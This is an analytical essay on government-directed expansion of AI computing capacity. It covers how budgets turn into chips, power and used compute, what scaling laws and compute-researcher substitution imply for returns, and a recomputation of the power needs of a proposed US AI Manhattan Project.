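# State-directed expansion of AI compute: does capacity become capability, and what limits it?

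## What a state-directed compute build-out is and where it can fail

Compute is the capacity to do the arithmetic that trains and runs AI models. It comes from specialised chips, which operators install by the thousand in data centres with their own power supply, cooling and networks. Private companies build most of the world's supply. A build-out is state-directed when a government decides how much capacity to add, where to put it or who may use it, and backs the decision with public money or legal power. China has the largest such programme; the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and several Gulf states have smaller ones. All of them are based on the expectation that more compute will bring better AI. But turning a budget into a better model takes several steps, and a programme can lose much of the value of its spending at any of them.

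### What the state does

The simplest way for a government to direct a compute build-out is to own the computers. The US Department of Energy owns the supercomputers at its national laboratories, and the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science, builds on them. A government can also finance firms that it does not own. The Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026) announced that two British state investors had backed Fractile, a designer of AI chips. A third option is to guarantee demand by promising to buy a product before it exists. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* commits £150 million to buying novel chips in this way.

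When an input is scarce, officials may decide who gets it. China plans to allocate its added output of advanced chips under state coordination, according to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc sẽ tăng gấp 5 lần sản lượng chip tiên tiến*, a Vietnamese report that draws on Nikkei Asia. Huawei would get the largest share, with smaller ones for Cambricon, Moore Threads, Alibaba's subsidiary T-Head and others. Governments can also make permits easier to get, which needs less money. The UK government is selecting AI Growth Zones, where it eases planning permission and grid connections for data centres.

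Requisition, in which the state takes control of private equipment, is the most forceful form of state direction. Britain requisitioned merchant ships in the Second World War, and the proposal for an AI Manhattan Project, a single national effort on the largest possible scale, raises the question of whether a government could do the same with chips. Having a data centre on its soil may not give a government control of it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States and found that US companies operate 18% of them by number and 48% by investment value. The host government can claim jurisdiction over these sites, but its control depends on its power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and international agreements. The percentages are rough because the researchers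 could not identify an operator for 53% of the projects.

Real programmes mix these forms. The UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026), worth £1.1 billion, combines state ownership, a purchase guarantee and financing. It includes £750 million for a national supercomputer that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology expects to deploy in 2030. That sum includes the £150 million purchase promise. A state bank will put up to £150 million more into a fund for hardware companies, led by private investors. In Richardson and colleagues' catalogue, public, private and mixed ownership are about equally common, though nearly all the supercomputers have some public ownership.

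Five American companies (Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft) had $230 billion of capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI*. A government with a billion pounds can influence who gets chips and where a data centre is built, but it can hardly change the world's total compute.

### From money to models

The chain runs from money to chips, then to powered clusters, then to compute in use, and finally to better models.

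How much compute a budget buys depends on which chips the buyer can get. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, found in *Chip performance per dollar* that a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB200 in late 2025 bought about 1.8 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on the older H100 and H200. A state without access to the newest generation therefore pays more for the same peak performance. Supply also limits how many chips a state can buy. In Epoch AI's model, each chip requires three separately supplied inputs: processed silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory beside an AI chip that feeds it data fast enough.

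Chips then need a building and electricity, and much of the electricity a data centre draws does not reach the chips. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*, citing Stanford University's AI Index, reports that AI data centres drew about 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, of which the chips used only 11.8. Installation also takes time. In Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Josh You estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s had been sold by the end of 2025, and that 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, or 12 million if it takes two.

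A running cluster still needs users, and they may want it for something other than advanced models. By one estimate, the five developers with the most resources had access to less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as recommender systems that choose what people see on social media.

Measuring these losses requires a few units. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and researchers measure the size of a training run, the computation that produces one AI model, in total FLOP. Capacity is a rate. China's official capacity figures are in EFLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 10^18 FLOP per second. Such figures are hard to interpret without the numerical precision, which is the number of bits used to represent each number. An H100 peaks at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit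 numbers and about half that on 16-bit numbers, so one EFLOPS requires about 500 H100s at 8-bit precision and about 1,000 at 16-bit. This is why a popular unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of H100s that would provide the same capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates it from peak 8-bit operations. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

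Suppose a government sets aside $5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, one of the largest sites, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents, 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. At that price, $5 billion should buy 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would need about 160 megawatts. The table tracks the money through a well-run programme and a leaky one, using made-up percentages.

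| Step | Well-run: share kept | H100-equivalents left | Leaky: share kept | H100-equivalents left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget at the best price | – | 100,000 | – | 100,000 |
| Chips delivered | 95% | 95,000 | 80% | 80,000 |
| Installed and powered | 95% | 90,250 | 75% | 60,000 |
| Hours rented | 90% | 81,225 | 60% | 36,000 |
| Peak rate achieved while rented | 40% | 32,490 | 30% | 10,800 |

The leaky programme ends with a third of the well-run programme's useful arithmetic because its losses multiply, even though no single loss looks disastrous. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If all the useful work went into one training run using 8-bit arithmetic, the well-run cluster could match that in about three months and the leaky cluster in about nine. How good the resulting model would be also depends on data,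 methods and the people who choose them.

The table also shows why a reported "utilisation" figure can mislead. Rack occupancy is the share of a data centre's equipment racks that are in use. Hours rented is the share of available chip time that customers have paid for, whether or not they run anything. Chip utilisation is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that useful work achieves. If the leaky programme built racks for all 80,000 of its H100-equivalents, an official could truthfully report its utilisation as 75% by racks, 60% by hours rented or 30% by chips. Chip utilisation never comes near 100%, even at the best sites, because the arithmetic units stand idle until data arrives from memory or another chip. Around 40% is a good result for a large training run.

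Peak arithmetic is an imperfect guide for the same reason. Epoch AI has built a second index, which accounts for memory and networking and estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once in agentic work (long tasks that a model does step by step). Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold on that index but only 2.6-fold in peak 8-bit operations. The index is a calculated estimate, and in a check with one model, Kimi K3, Nvidia's GB300 delivered about half the throughput that the index implied, according to a Russian report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026).

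### Bottlenecks, binding constraints and hard limits

A step in a build-out often caps output, so doubling the money does not always double the result. The example leaves this out because every loss in the invented programme is a fraction. If the local grid can power only 60,000 H100-equivalents, doubling the chip budget raises the number delivered to 160,000, but the number running stays at 60,000. Power is then the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage sets total output at a given time, so that adding other inputs gains little.

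Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, describe 15 chip designers competing for limited 7-nanometre-class production lines at SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. They judge this shortage more immediate than any lack of design skill. If they are right, subsidising a sixteenth designer would add few chips or none. SMIC itself had increased spending without increasing output. According to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*, its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that the company had bought some key machines before the supporting equipment, so they might not form production lines that year. Relieving one shortage also tends to expose another, so a list of shortages does not show which to fix first.

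A bottleneck is a constraint that money and effort can ease within the period considered, and a hard limit is one that they cannot. Which term applies therefore depends on the period. A grid connection that takes three years is a hard limit for a programme with an 18-month deadline and a bottleneck for one with a ten-year horizon. Two analysts can agree on every fact about a power grid and still disagree about whether it "limits" AI because they are considering different periods.

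Limits on growth are also confused with limits on level. A country that can install at most 100,000 H100-equivalents a year has a limit on growth. Its stock doubles in the second year, rises by half in the third and by a tenth in the eleventh, and keeps rising until old chips retire as fast as new ones arrive. A country with 160 megawatts and no prospect of more has a limit on the level of power, and it can add compute only by swapping in more efficient chips. You makes the same distinction for the world as a whole. He doubts that the leading developers can keep quadrupling their compute every year once they use most of the world's supply, because spending would then have to more than double annually from something like $1 trillion. But he doesn't expect growth to stop abruptly, since even flat spending would enlarge the stock for years.

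Lead times, meaning the time from planning a project to finishing it, limit how fast compute can grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors prefer to scale up in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, checking the returns from each step before starting the next. As lead times lengthen, each step takes longer and growth slows. A government that owes investors no return could keep building without pausing to check, which is one of the better arguments for state direction. But it would still have to wait for construction, and it would lose the chance to change course after a disappointing step.

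### How fast the world's capacity is growing

In October 2026 Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that new global AI computing capacity, meaning the computing power of the chips sold in a quarter, is doubling every nine months. It has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing since 2024, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Nvidia had recognised no Rubin sales by the end of July.

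Epoch AI uses company accounts, disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports to estimate how many chips of each type reached customers. It converts these counts into H100-equivalents, adds them up by quarter and fits a trend. Most of the estimates for individual chip types have a 90% range that spans a factor of about two. The trend also depends on the starting date. The January 2026 edition, *AI chip production*, fitted a steady exponential to sales since 2022, including the surge, and found 3.3-fold growth per year, a doubling every seven months.

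The series counts chips delivered, whether or not they are running, so it measures the second link in the chain. It covers five designers, only one of them Chinese (Huawei), which makes it a weaker guide to China than to the United States. Its growth rate is also not that of the total stock, although Satariano, Mozur and colleagues applied a nine-month doubling to all the chips in the world's data centres in *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*. The two rates stay close while growth is steady and diverge when it slows. The record for the largest single data centre has risen faster than either, doubling every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

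The faster sales of computing power grow, the further a state programme falls behind when it is delayed. In June 2026 the British government announced its new supercomputer, for deployment in 2030. If quarterly sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, chipmakers would be selling about 25 times as much computing power per quarter by the start of 2030 as at the announcement. If growth slowed to a doubling every 18 months, they would still be selling about five times as much.

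## Theory of how added compute turns into better AI

A developer that gets more working chips can improve its AI by training a larger model on more data, or by running more experiments to find better methods. Researchers study larger training runs with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many runs. To study the experiments, they have borrowed a formula from economics that treats AI research as production, with compute and researchers as the inputs. Extra compute brings diminishing returns in both cases, but the returns from experiments can run out much sooner.

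### Scaling laws

During training a language model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts, so lower is better. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They fitted this formula to the final losses:

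loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by limited training. Compute can shrink only these two terms, whose sum is the reducible loss.

A training run takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. To get the lowest loss from C FLOP, a developer should raise N in proportion to C^(β/(α+β)) and D in proportion to C^(α/(α+β)). Both penalties then shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Hoffmann and colleagues estimated α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, which gives a combined exponent of 0.155. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%, since 10^(−0.155) ≈ 0.70.

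That fit contained a mistake. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from their positions and colours in a published chart, refitted the formula, and found that the original fitting procedure had stopped too early. The original fit implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods pointed to about 20. The corrected exponents are α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, which mean that ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 34%. The difference between the fits grows with scale, and halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute on the corrected fit but about 88 times on the original. The corrected fit still supports the advice to enlarge models and data at the same rate, which *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed.

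These returns depend on having more data. Ten times the compute requires about three times as many training tokens. If a developer starts with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and cannot get more text, then on the corrected fit, the first tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss by 29%, the next by 18% and the one after that by 10%. No amount of compute could cut it by more than about half in total, because the part of the loss caused by limited data would remain.

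The 2022 formula describes only the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. Developers now also spend heavily on later stages, such as reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and learns from its score. Scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026). The arithmetic above is therefore a guide to the general shape of the returns, but a poor forecast of how any particular new model will perform.

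### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Most of the loss is irreducible, so added compute lowers the total by an even smaller percentage than the reducible part. On the corrected fit, the 70-billion-parameter model has a loss of about 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. Ten times the compute would lower the total to about 1.92, a drop of less than 3%.

Hoffmann and colleagues' test shows how much such a small change in loss can affect performance. They built that model, called Chinchilla, with the same compute budget as Gopher, an earlier model with four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the training tokens. The corrected formula puts Gopher's loss at about 2.00, just over 1% higher than Chinchilla's. But Chinchilla answered 67.5% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven percentage points better than Gopher.

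A small drop in loss can produce a large gain in capability, partly because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes a 50-step task 36% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it 61% of the time. Loss is also an average over all tokens, including many that even a weak model can predict, such as the end of a common phrase. An improvement on the few difficult tokens barely moves the average, even though getting the answer right may depend on them.

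A loss formula does not predict which abilities a government will get from added compute, so estimating those requires comparing compute with performance directly. Cunningham and colleagues do this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The slope they use implies that a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points. For comparison, 16 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2025, from its later Claude Opus 4.8. The relationship between the score and the logarithm of compute has been close to a straight line over many orders of magnitude, so each further 15 points requires another tenfold increase. However, the slope may overstate the effect of compute if the models with the most compute also tended to use the newest methods, because some of the gain would then have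 come from those methods.

### AI research as production

Better methods can substitute for chips. On the corrected fit, a run that split its budget as Chinchilla's did could have matched Gopher with about half the compute. Such improvements are called algorithmic progress. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain from these improvements, so a developer whose methods become twice as efficient doubles its effective compute with the same chips.

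Finding such methods takes researchers with ideas and chips on which to test them. Economists usually describe production from two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula:

Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is research output, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour and a is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case adding more of only one soon stops helping. Economists have applied the same formula to the Soviet economy, where capital grew faster than labour.

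In an example with equal weights, compute, labour and output all start at 1, and a government then increases compute tenfold without adding researchers. If the elasticity is 0.5, ρ is −1 and output rises to 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8. Even unlimited compute would only remove the first term and raise output to 1/0.5, or 2. If the elasticity is 1, the formula reduces to the square root of K × L, and output rises to 3.2. If it is 2, ρ is 0.5 and output rises to (0.5 × √10 + 0.5)², or 4.3.

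| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the compute | Output with 100 times the compute | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | none |

If the government could also multiply the number of equally good researchers by ten, output would rise tenfold at any elasticity.

The effect of added compute also depends on its weight relative to other inputs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates that compute makes up about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. If companies spend sensibly, an input's share of spending indicates how much a little more of it would add. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, ten times as much compute raises output 2.5-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 4.6-fold at 1 and 6-fold at 2.

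The starting ratio of research labour to compute can matter even more. With the same equal weights and elasticity of 0.5, a country that begins with ten units of research labour for each unit of compute raises its output 5.5-fold when it expands compute tenfold. If it begins with ten units of compute for each unit of labour, the same expansion raises output by only 9%. A country with many good researchers and few chips therefore gains much more from added compute than one with many chips and too few researchers.

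### Attempts to measure the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) made the first attempt to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at leading AI developers. It uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. It assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of compute and staff for the research they want to do. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company that can easily swap one for the other will buy much more compute per employee. If it cannot, the mix will hardly change.

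The test has two versions. The first uses raw compute as the input and gives an estimated elasticity of substitution of 2.58. A 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute went with a 2.6% rise in compute per employee, so researchers and compute look like strong substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments that a company could run at close to the scale of its largest models, and gives an estimate of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments, and vice versa.

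The estimates conflict because the same purchases become cheaper relative to wages in one version and more expensive in the other. The price of a unit of computing fell steeply relative to wages, and companies shifted their spending towards it, as they would if it could replace staff. But the largest training runs grew so quickly that the price of an experiment at that scale rose faster than wages. By that measure, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, presumably because they could not do without it.

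How much a state programme's added compute speeds up research depends heavily on how easily compute can substitute for researchers. With equal weights on the two and a fixed research staff, ten times the compute would raise research output 4.6-fold if the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, and not at all if it is zero. In the large-experiment version of the model, a developer that also makes its largest training run ten times bigger can run no more large experiments than before, because each one needs ten times the compute.

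The data cannot settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this estimate could be badly wrong. It also means that the number of large experiments never changes in their data, although the second version is meant to measure the effect of that number. The raw-compute version has better data, but its result depends on how compute prices are calculated. When they used a different method, the elasticity fell to 0.89, just below the threshold of 1 that separates complements from substitutes. Their headcounts also include sales and office staff.

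Experiments would provide better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing what they achieve. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much faster they would progress if their staff, their compute or both were doubled. A government that funds many laboratories could run the randomized experiment itself at little extra cost.

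### What holds research back

Supporters of large build-outs argue that AI is an experimental field, so whoever can run more experiments will learn more. Developers allocate their compute as if this were true. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Chinese companies appear to divide their compute similarly.

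Some methods may also be impossible to find on small machines. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues explore an extreme version in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the available methods and T is training compute. If A is 10 and T is 1, capability is 1, because the developer lacks the compute to exploit its methods. Raising T to 10 lifts capability to 100. Beyond that point methods are the limit, and another tenfold increase in compute raises capability only tenfold. A country with old chips that can copy advanced methods from abroad could still be below that point, where capability grows with the square of compute. Cunningham and colleagues add, though, that developers may have found methods suited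 to large machines simply because they had large machines. Under a lasting shortage, they might look for different ones.

The argument from experiments supports relieving a compute shortage more strongly than it supports unlimited building. If nothing can replace compute, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers must be below 1. Researchers are then indispensable too, so the gains from adding compute soon reach a ceiling unless the supply of researchers also grows.

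Sceptics point to skilled staff, to ideas and to time. The shortage of skilled staff is what the ceiling in the formula represents. The other two objections need a second equation, which Whitfill and Wu use to turn research output into better methods:

improvement per year = θ × A^φ × Y^λ

A is again the quality of existing methods, Y is research output and θ is a constant. If φ is below 1, each further percentage gain in A takes more research than the last. A one-off rise in research output then speeds up progress for a while and leaves methods permanently better than they would have been, but the growth rate gradually returns to its earlier level. Cunningham and colleagues note that studies of older industries, from agriculture to semiconductors, find φ well below 1.

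The exponent λ represents the limits of working in parallel. At λ = 0.5, quadrupling research output only doubles the pace. Time limits progress more strictly than this equation implies. Ho and Whitfill observe that nobody could make unlimited progress in five minutes, however many brilliant researchers were at work, because experiments have to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. A cluster ten times larger can run ten experiments at once, and may finish each sooner by spreading it over more chips, but researchers still have to see one result before they can design the experiment that follows from it.

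*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers the reverse case, in which research labour becomes unlimited while compute stays fixed. If labour and compute have equal weights, the formula is symmetrical, so the same ceilings apply. Estimates for other parts of the economy put the elasticity between about 0.45 and 0.87, which would cap the speed of research at between twice and 100 times today's. Forethought finds the lower figures implausible for AI and prefers an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. It argues that companies can reorganise their work around whatever is plentiful, and that economists measured these elasticities over small changes in the mix of inputs. It adds that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for a decade, so progress should have slowed if it depended on experiments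 at the largest scale, but it did not. This is a good objection to Whitfill and Wu's estimate of zero. However, total compute for experiments grew enormously over the same decade, so we can't conclude that researchers could have managed without that growth.

A tenfold build-out of compute raises research output 2.8-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 3.2-fold at 1, so the choice of elasticity within Forethought's range makes little difference. The dispute over elasticity matters only when one input grows by a factor of thousands while the other stays fixed.

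A rough calculation suggests that extra compute brings a larger and more dependable gain through training than through experiments, provided there is enough data. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and the efficiency of methods have both been tripling each year, so a proportional rise in effort eventually produces an equal proportional rise in efficiency. Suppose a developer gets ten times the compute for both training and experiments but keeps the same staff. The larger training run adds about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If compute and staff have equal weight in research effort, the extra experiments eventually add about 4 points when the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, 7.5 when it is 1 and 9.5 when it is 2. A country that is behind may also be able to copy published methods, which makes its own experiments less urgent.

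### When AI systems do the research

All of this assumes that people do the research. If AI systems take over part of it, better models help produce better methods, which then produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback could keep progress speeding up even if the supply of researchers and chips stops growing.

The calculation multiplies three quantities. The first is the return to research, put at 1 because research effort and efficiency have grown at the same rate. The second is the effect of efficiency on capability, about 6.5 index points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of effective compute. The third is how much one extra index point raises research effort, for which there is hardly any direct evidence. The product exceeds 1 if each point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

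To see whether AI is close to this threshold, the paper uses a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that an advanced model made them four times as productive. The benefit was close to zero in early 2025, and AI has gained 16 points since then, so productivity rose by about 9% per point. The paper concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself but is probably getting stronger.

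Modest revisions to the inputs could change this conclusion. The paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point. But it also cites an estimate that methods improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other inputs unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. In a 2026 note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call the calculation very loose. They don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

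Feedback below the threshold for an explosion still makes added compute more valuable. At 9% per point, a 1% increase in effective compute eventually leads to about 0.6% more, which leads to another 0.3% and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. At 4% per point, the total is about 1.4%. A build-out could therefore be worth noticeably more than its direct effect if its users use the resulting models for research.

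The constant-elasticity formula also gives very different answers once AI systems can do everything researchers do. Suppose the weights are again equal and research labour has become 100 times as plentiful, while compute has not changed. At an elasticity of 0.5, ten times the compute now multiplies output by about nine, compared with 1.8 when researchers were scarce. At an elasticity of 2, it raises output by only about 40%, because the plentiful labour has already replaced most of the need for experiments. A compute build-out therefore gains more from automating researchers when research depends more strongly on experiments.

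AI systems that do research also run on chips. A government that adds compute can use some of it for experiments and some for more AI workers, so both inputs grow. Once human labour is a negligible part of the total, ten times the compute raises research output tenfold, whatever the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. Skilled staff are then no longer scarce, but new ideas are still hard to find and results still take time. Whitfill and Wu show that if compute stayed fixed and the elasticity were below 1, progress could explode only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved, which they think is fairly implausible. Forethought replies that experiments also need less compute as methods become more efficient, so a fixed stock of chips could run a growing number of them.

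Partial automation would bring less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. Making AI workers cheaper or more numerous then helps only until the human tasks become the bottleneck. Further progress requires AI that can do more of those tasks. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, so it can't be used to determine whether human work or compute would limit progress first.

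Tests of current AI agents suggest that AI research still needs people. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR set six AI models to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each could spend up to $10,000 and started from a version that contributors had already improved many times. Human work on the contest costs very roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found their first improvements cheaply but made hardly any further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to robots that pick only the low-hanging apples. While that holds, buying more compute to run more agents will not make up for a shortage of good researchers.

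## Engineering estimates of how large a national project could grow

A government can benefit from a larger training run only if it can carry one out. Engineering estimates assess whether it can by calculating how many chips a budget buys, how much electricity they need and how soon everything could be in place. These estimates can show that a plan is physically impossible, but they are less useful for predicting how well a real programme would run, because they usually assume that money and political support are available.

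### The AI Manhattan Project estimate

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) estimates that such a programme could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the training compute of Grok 3, the largest run known when the estimate was made. The estimate assumes that the US government starts the project, merges private companies' computing resources into it and spends about as large a share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. If training runs instead kept growing fourfold a year from Grok 3, they would reach that size in the second half of 2029, so the project would get there about two years earlier.

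The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak and Apollo 0.8%, equivalent to about $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. Berg and Ho use the larger figure for three years and put 80% of it into hardware. They estimate that a dollar spent on H100s buys 2.2 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second, and that this improves by 30% a year. The three budgets together therefore buy:

0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.69) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10^10 ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 operations per second

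That is the capacity of about 17 million H100s. They would perform 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation, using 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the rate.

As a cross-check, Berg and Ho extrapolate Nvidia's sales to US customers and add the chips those customers already have. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents, which they say could perform about 3 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days. The assumptions of their first calculation would instead give 1.9 × 10^29, which is closer to their headline estimate.

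The two methods agree partly because they describe much the same chips. In the second, American customers spend about $230 billion a year on hardware without any national project, which is close to the entire Apollo-sized budget. The project would therefore need control of chips that companies were going to buy anyway more than it would need extra production. If the government bid for chips on top of private demand, prices would rise, an effect Berg and Ho acknowledge leaving out.

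The schedule is also tight. To finish by the end of 2027, a 100-day run has to start by 22 September, with all the chips installed and powered. Chips improve each year, so the third budget buys 42% of the total capacity, and most of that year's deliveries would have to arrive in the first nine months. With only the last two budgets, the run shrinks to about 9 × 10^28 FLOP, and with only the last one, to 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

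### Recomputing the power figure

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, compared with New York City's average consumption of 5.7 gigawatts. They assume that a server with eight H100s requires 10,200 watts, that cooling and other overheads add 10%, and that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year, but their notes do not give the mix of chips by year. The table assumes that the compute is spread over 2025 to 2027, as in the budget calculation, which roughly halves the power per H100-equivalent.

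| Step | Watts per H100-equivalent | Total for 27 million |
|---|---|---|
| H100 with its share of the server | 1,275 | 34 GW |
| With 10% overhead | 1,403 | 38 GW |
| With newer, more efficient chips | 701 | 19 GW |
| Multiplied by 40% utilisation | 280 | 7.6 GW |

The result is close to the published 7.4 gigawatts, but the last step, multiplying by 40%, is hard to justify. A chip that achieves 40% of its peak rate still uses electricity the rest of the time, because its memory and network links are moving data. Some reduction may be reasonable, since chips do not always draw their full rated power, but a site needs enough supply for its peaks, and nearly all the chips in a training run are busy at once. Without the 40% factor, the published figure rises to 18.5 gigawatts.

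Other forecasters leave the factor out. Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* allows 1,700 watts for each H100 in a data centre, so the 16,000 that trained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 27 megawatts. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, allows 700 watts per H100-equivalent in 2026 and 550 in 2027. At Dean's rates, 27 million H100-equivalents would need 15 to 19 gigawatts.

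Even this may be too low. If AI data centres drew 29.6 gigawatts in late 2025, as Stanford's AI Index estimates, and about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold, each H100-equivalent accounted for nearly 1,500 watts on average. Many of those chips were older than the ones the project would buy, so 18.5 gigawatts remains a reasonable central figure.

The correction undermines Berg and Ho's claim that power would not be a bottleneck for a while. They point to 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired plants due in 2027 that nobody had planned in 2021. That would cover the original requirement of 7.4 gigawatts, but less than half of the corrected 18.5. Getting the electricity to the chips by September 2027 would be harder than paying for the plants. Berg and Ho estimate that the plants would cost about $8 billion, and even 2.5 times that would be under 3% of the three-year budget.

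### What a state adds when companies already spend more

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. This is three times the yearly budget in the Manhattan Project estimate.

Not all of this spending goes to AI hardware. Dean expected the same four companies to spend $183 billion of the $320 billion they had announced for 2025 on AI servers. If that share held in 2026, they would spend about $415 billion on servers, compared with $195 billion a year for hardware in Berg and Ho's project. Public money on the scale of Apollo would still be a large addition if chipmakers could supply the chips, but it would no longer put a government far ahead of the market. The case for a national project therefore depends more on what a government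 can do besides spending money.

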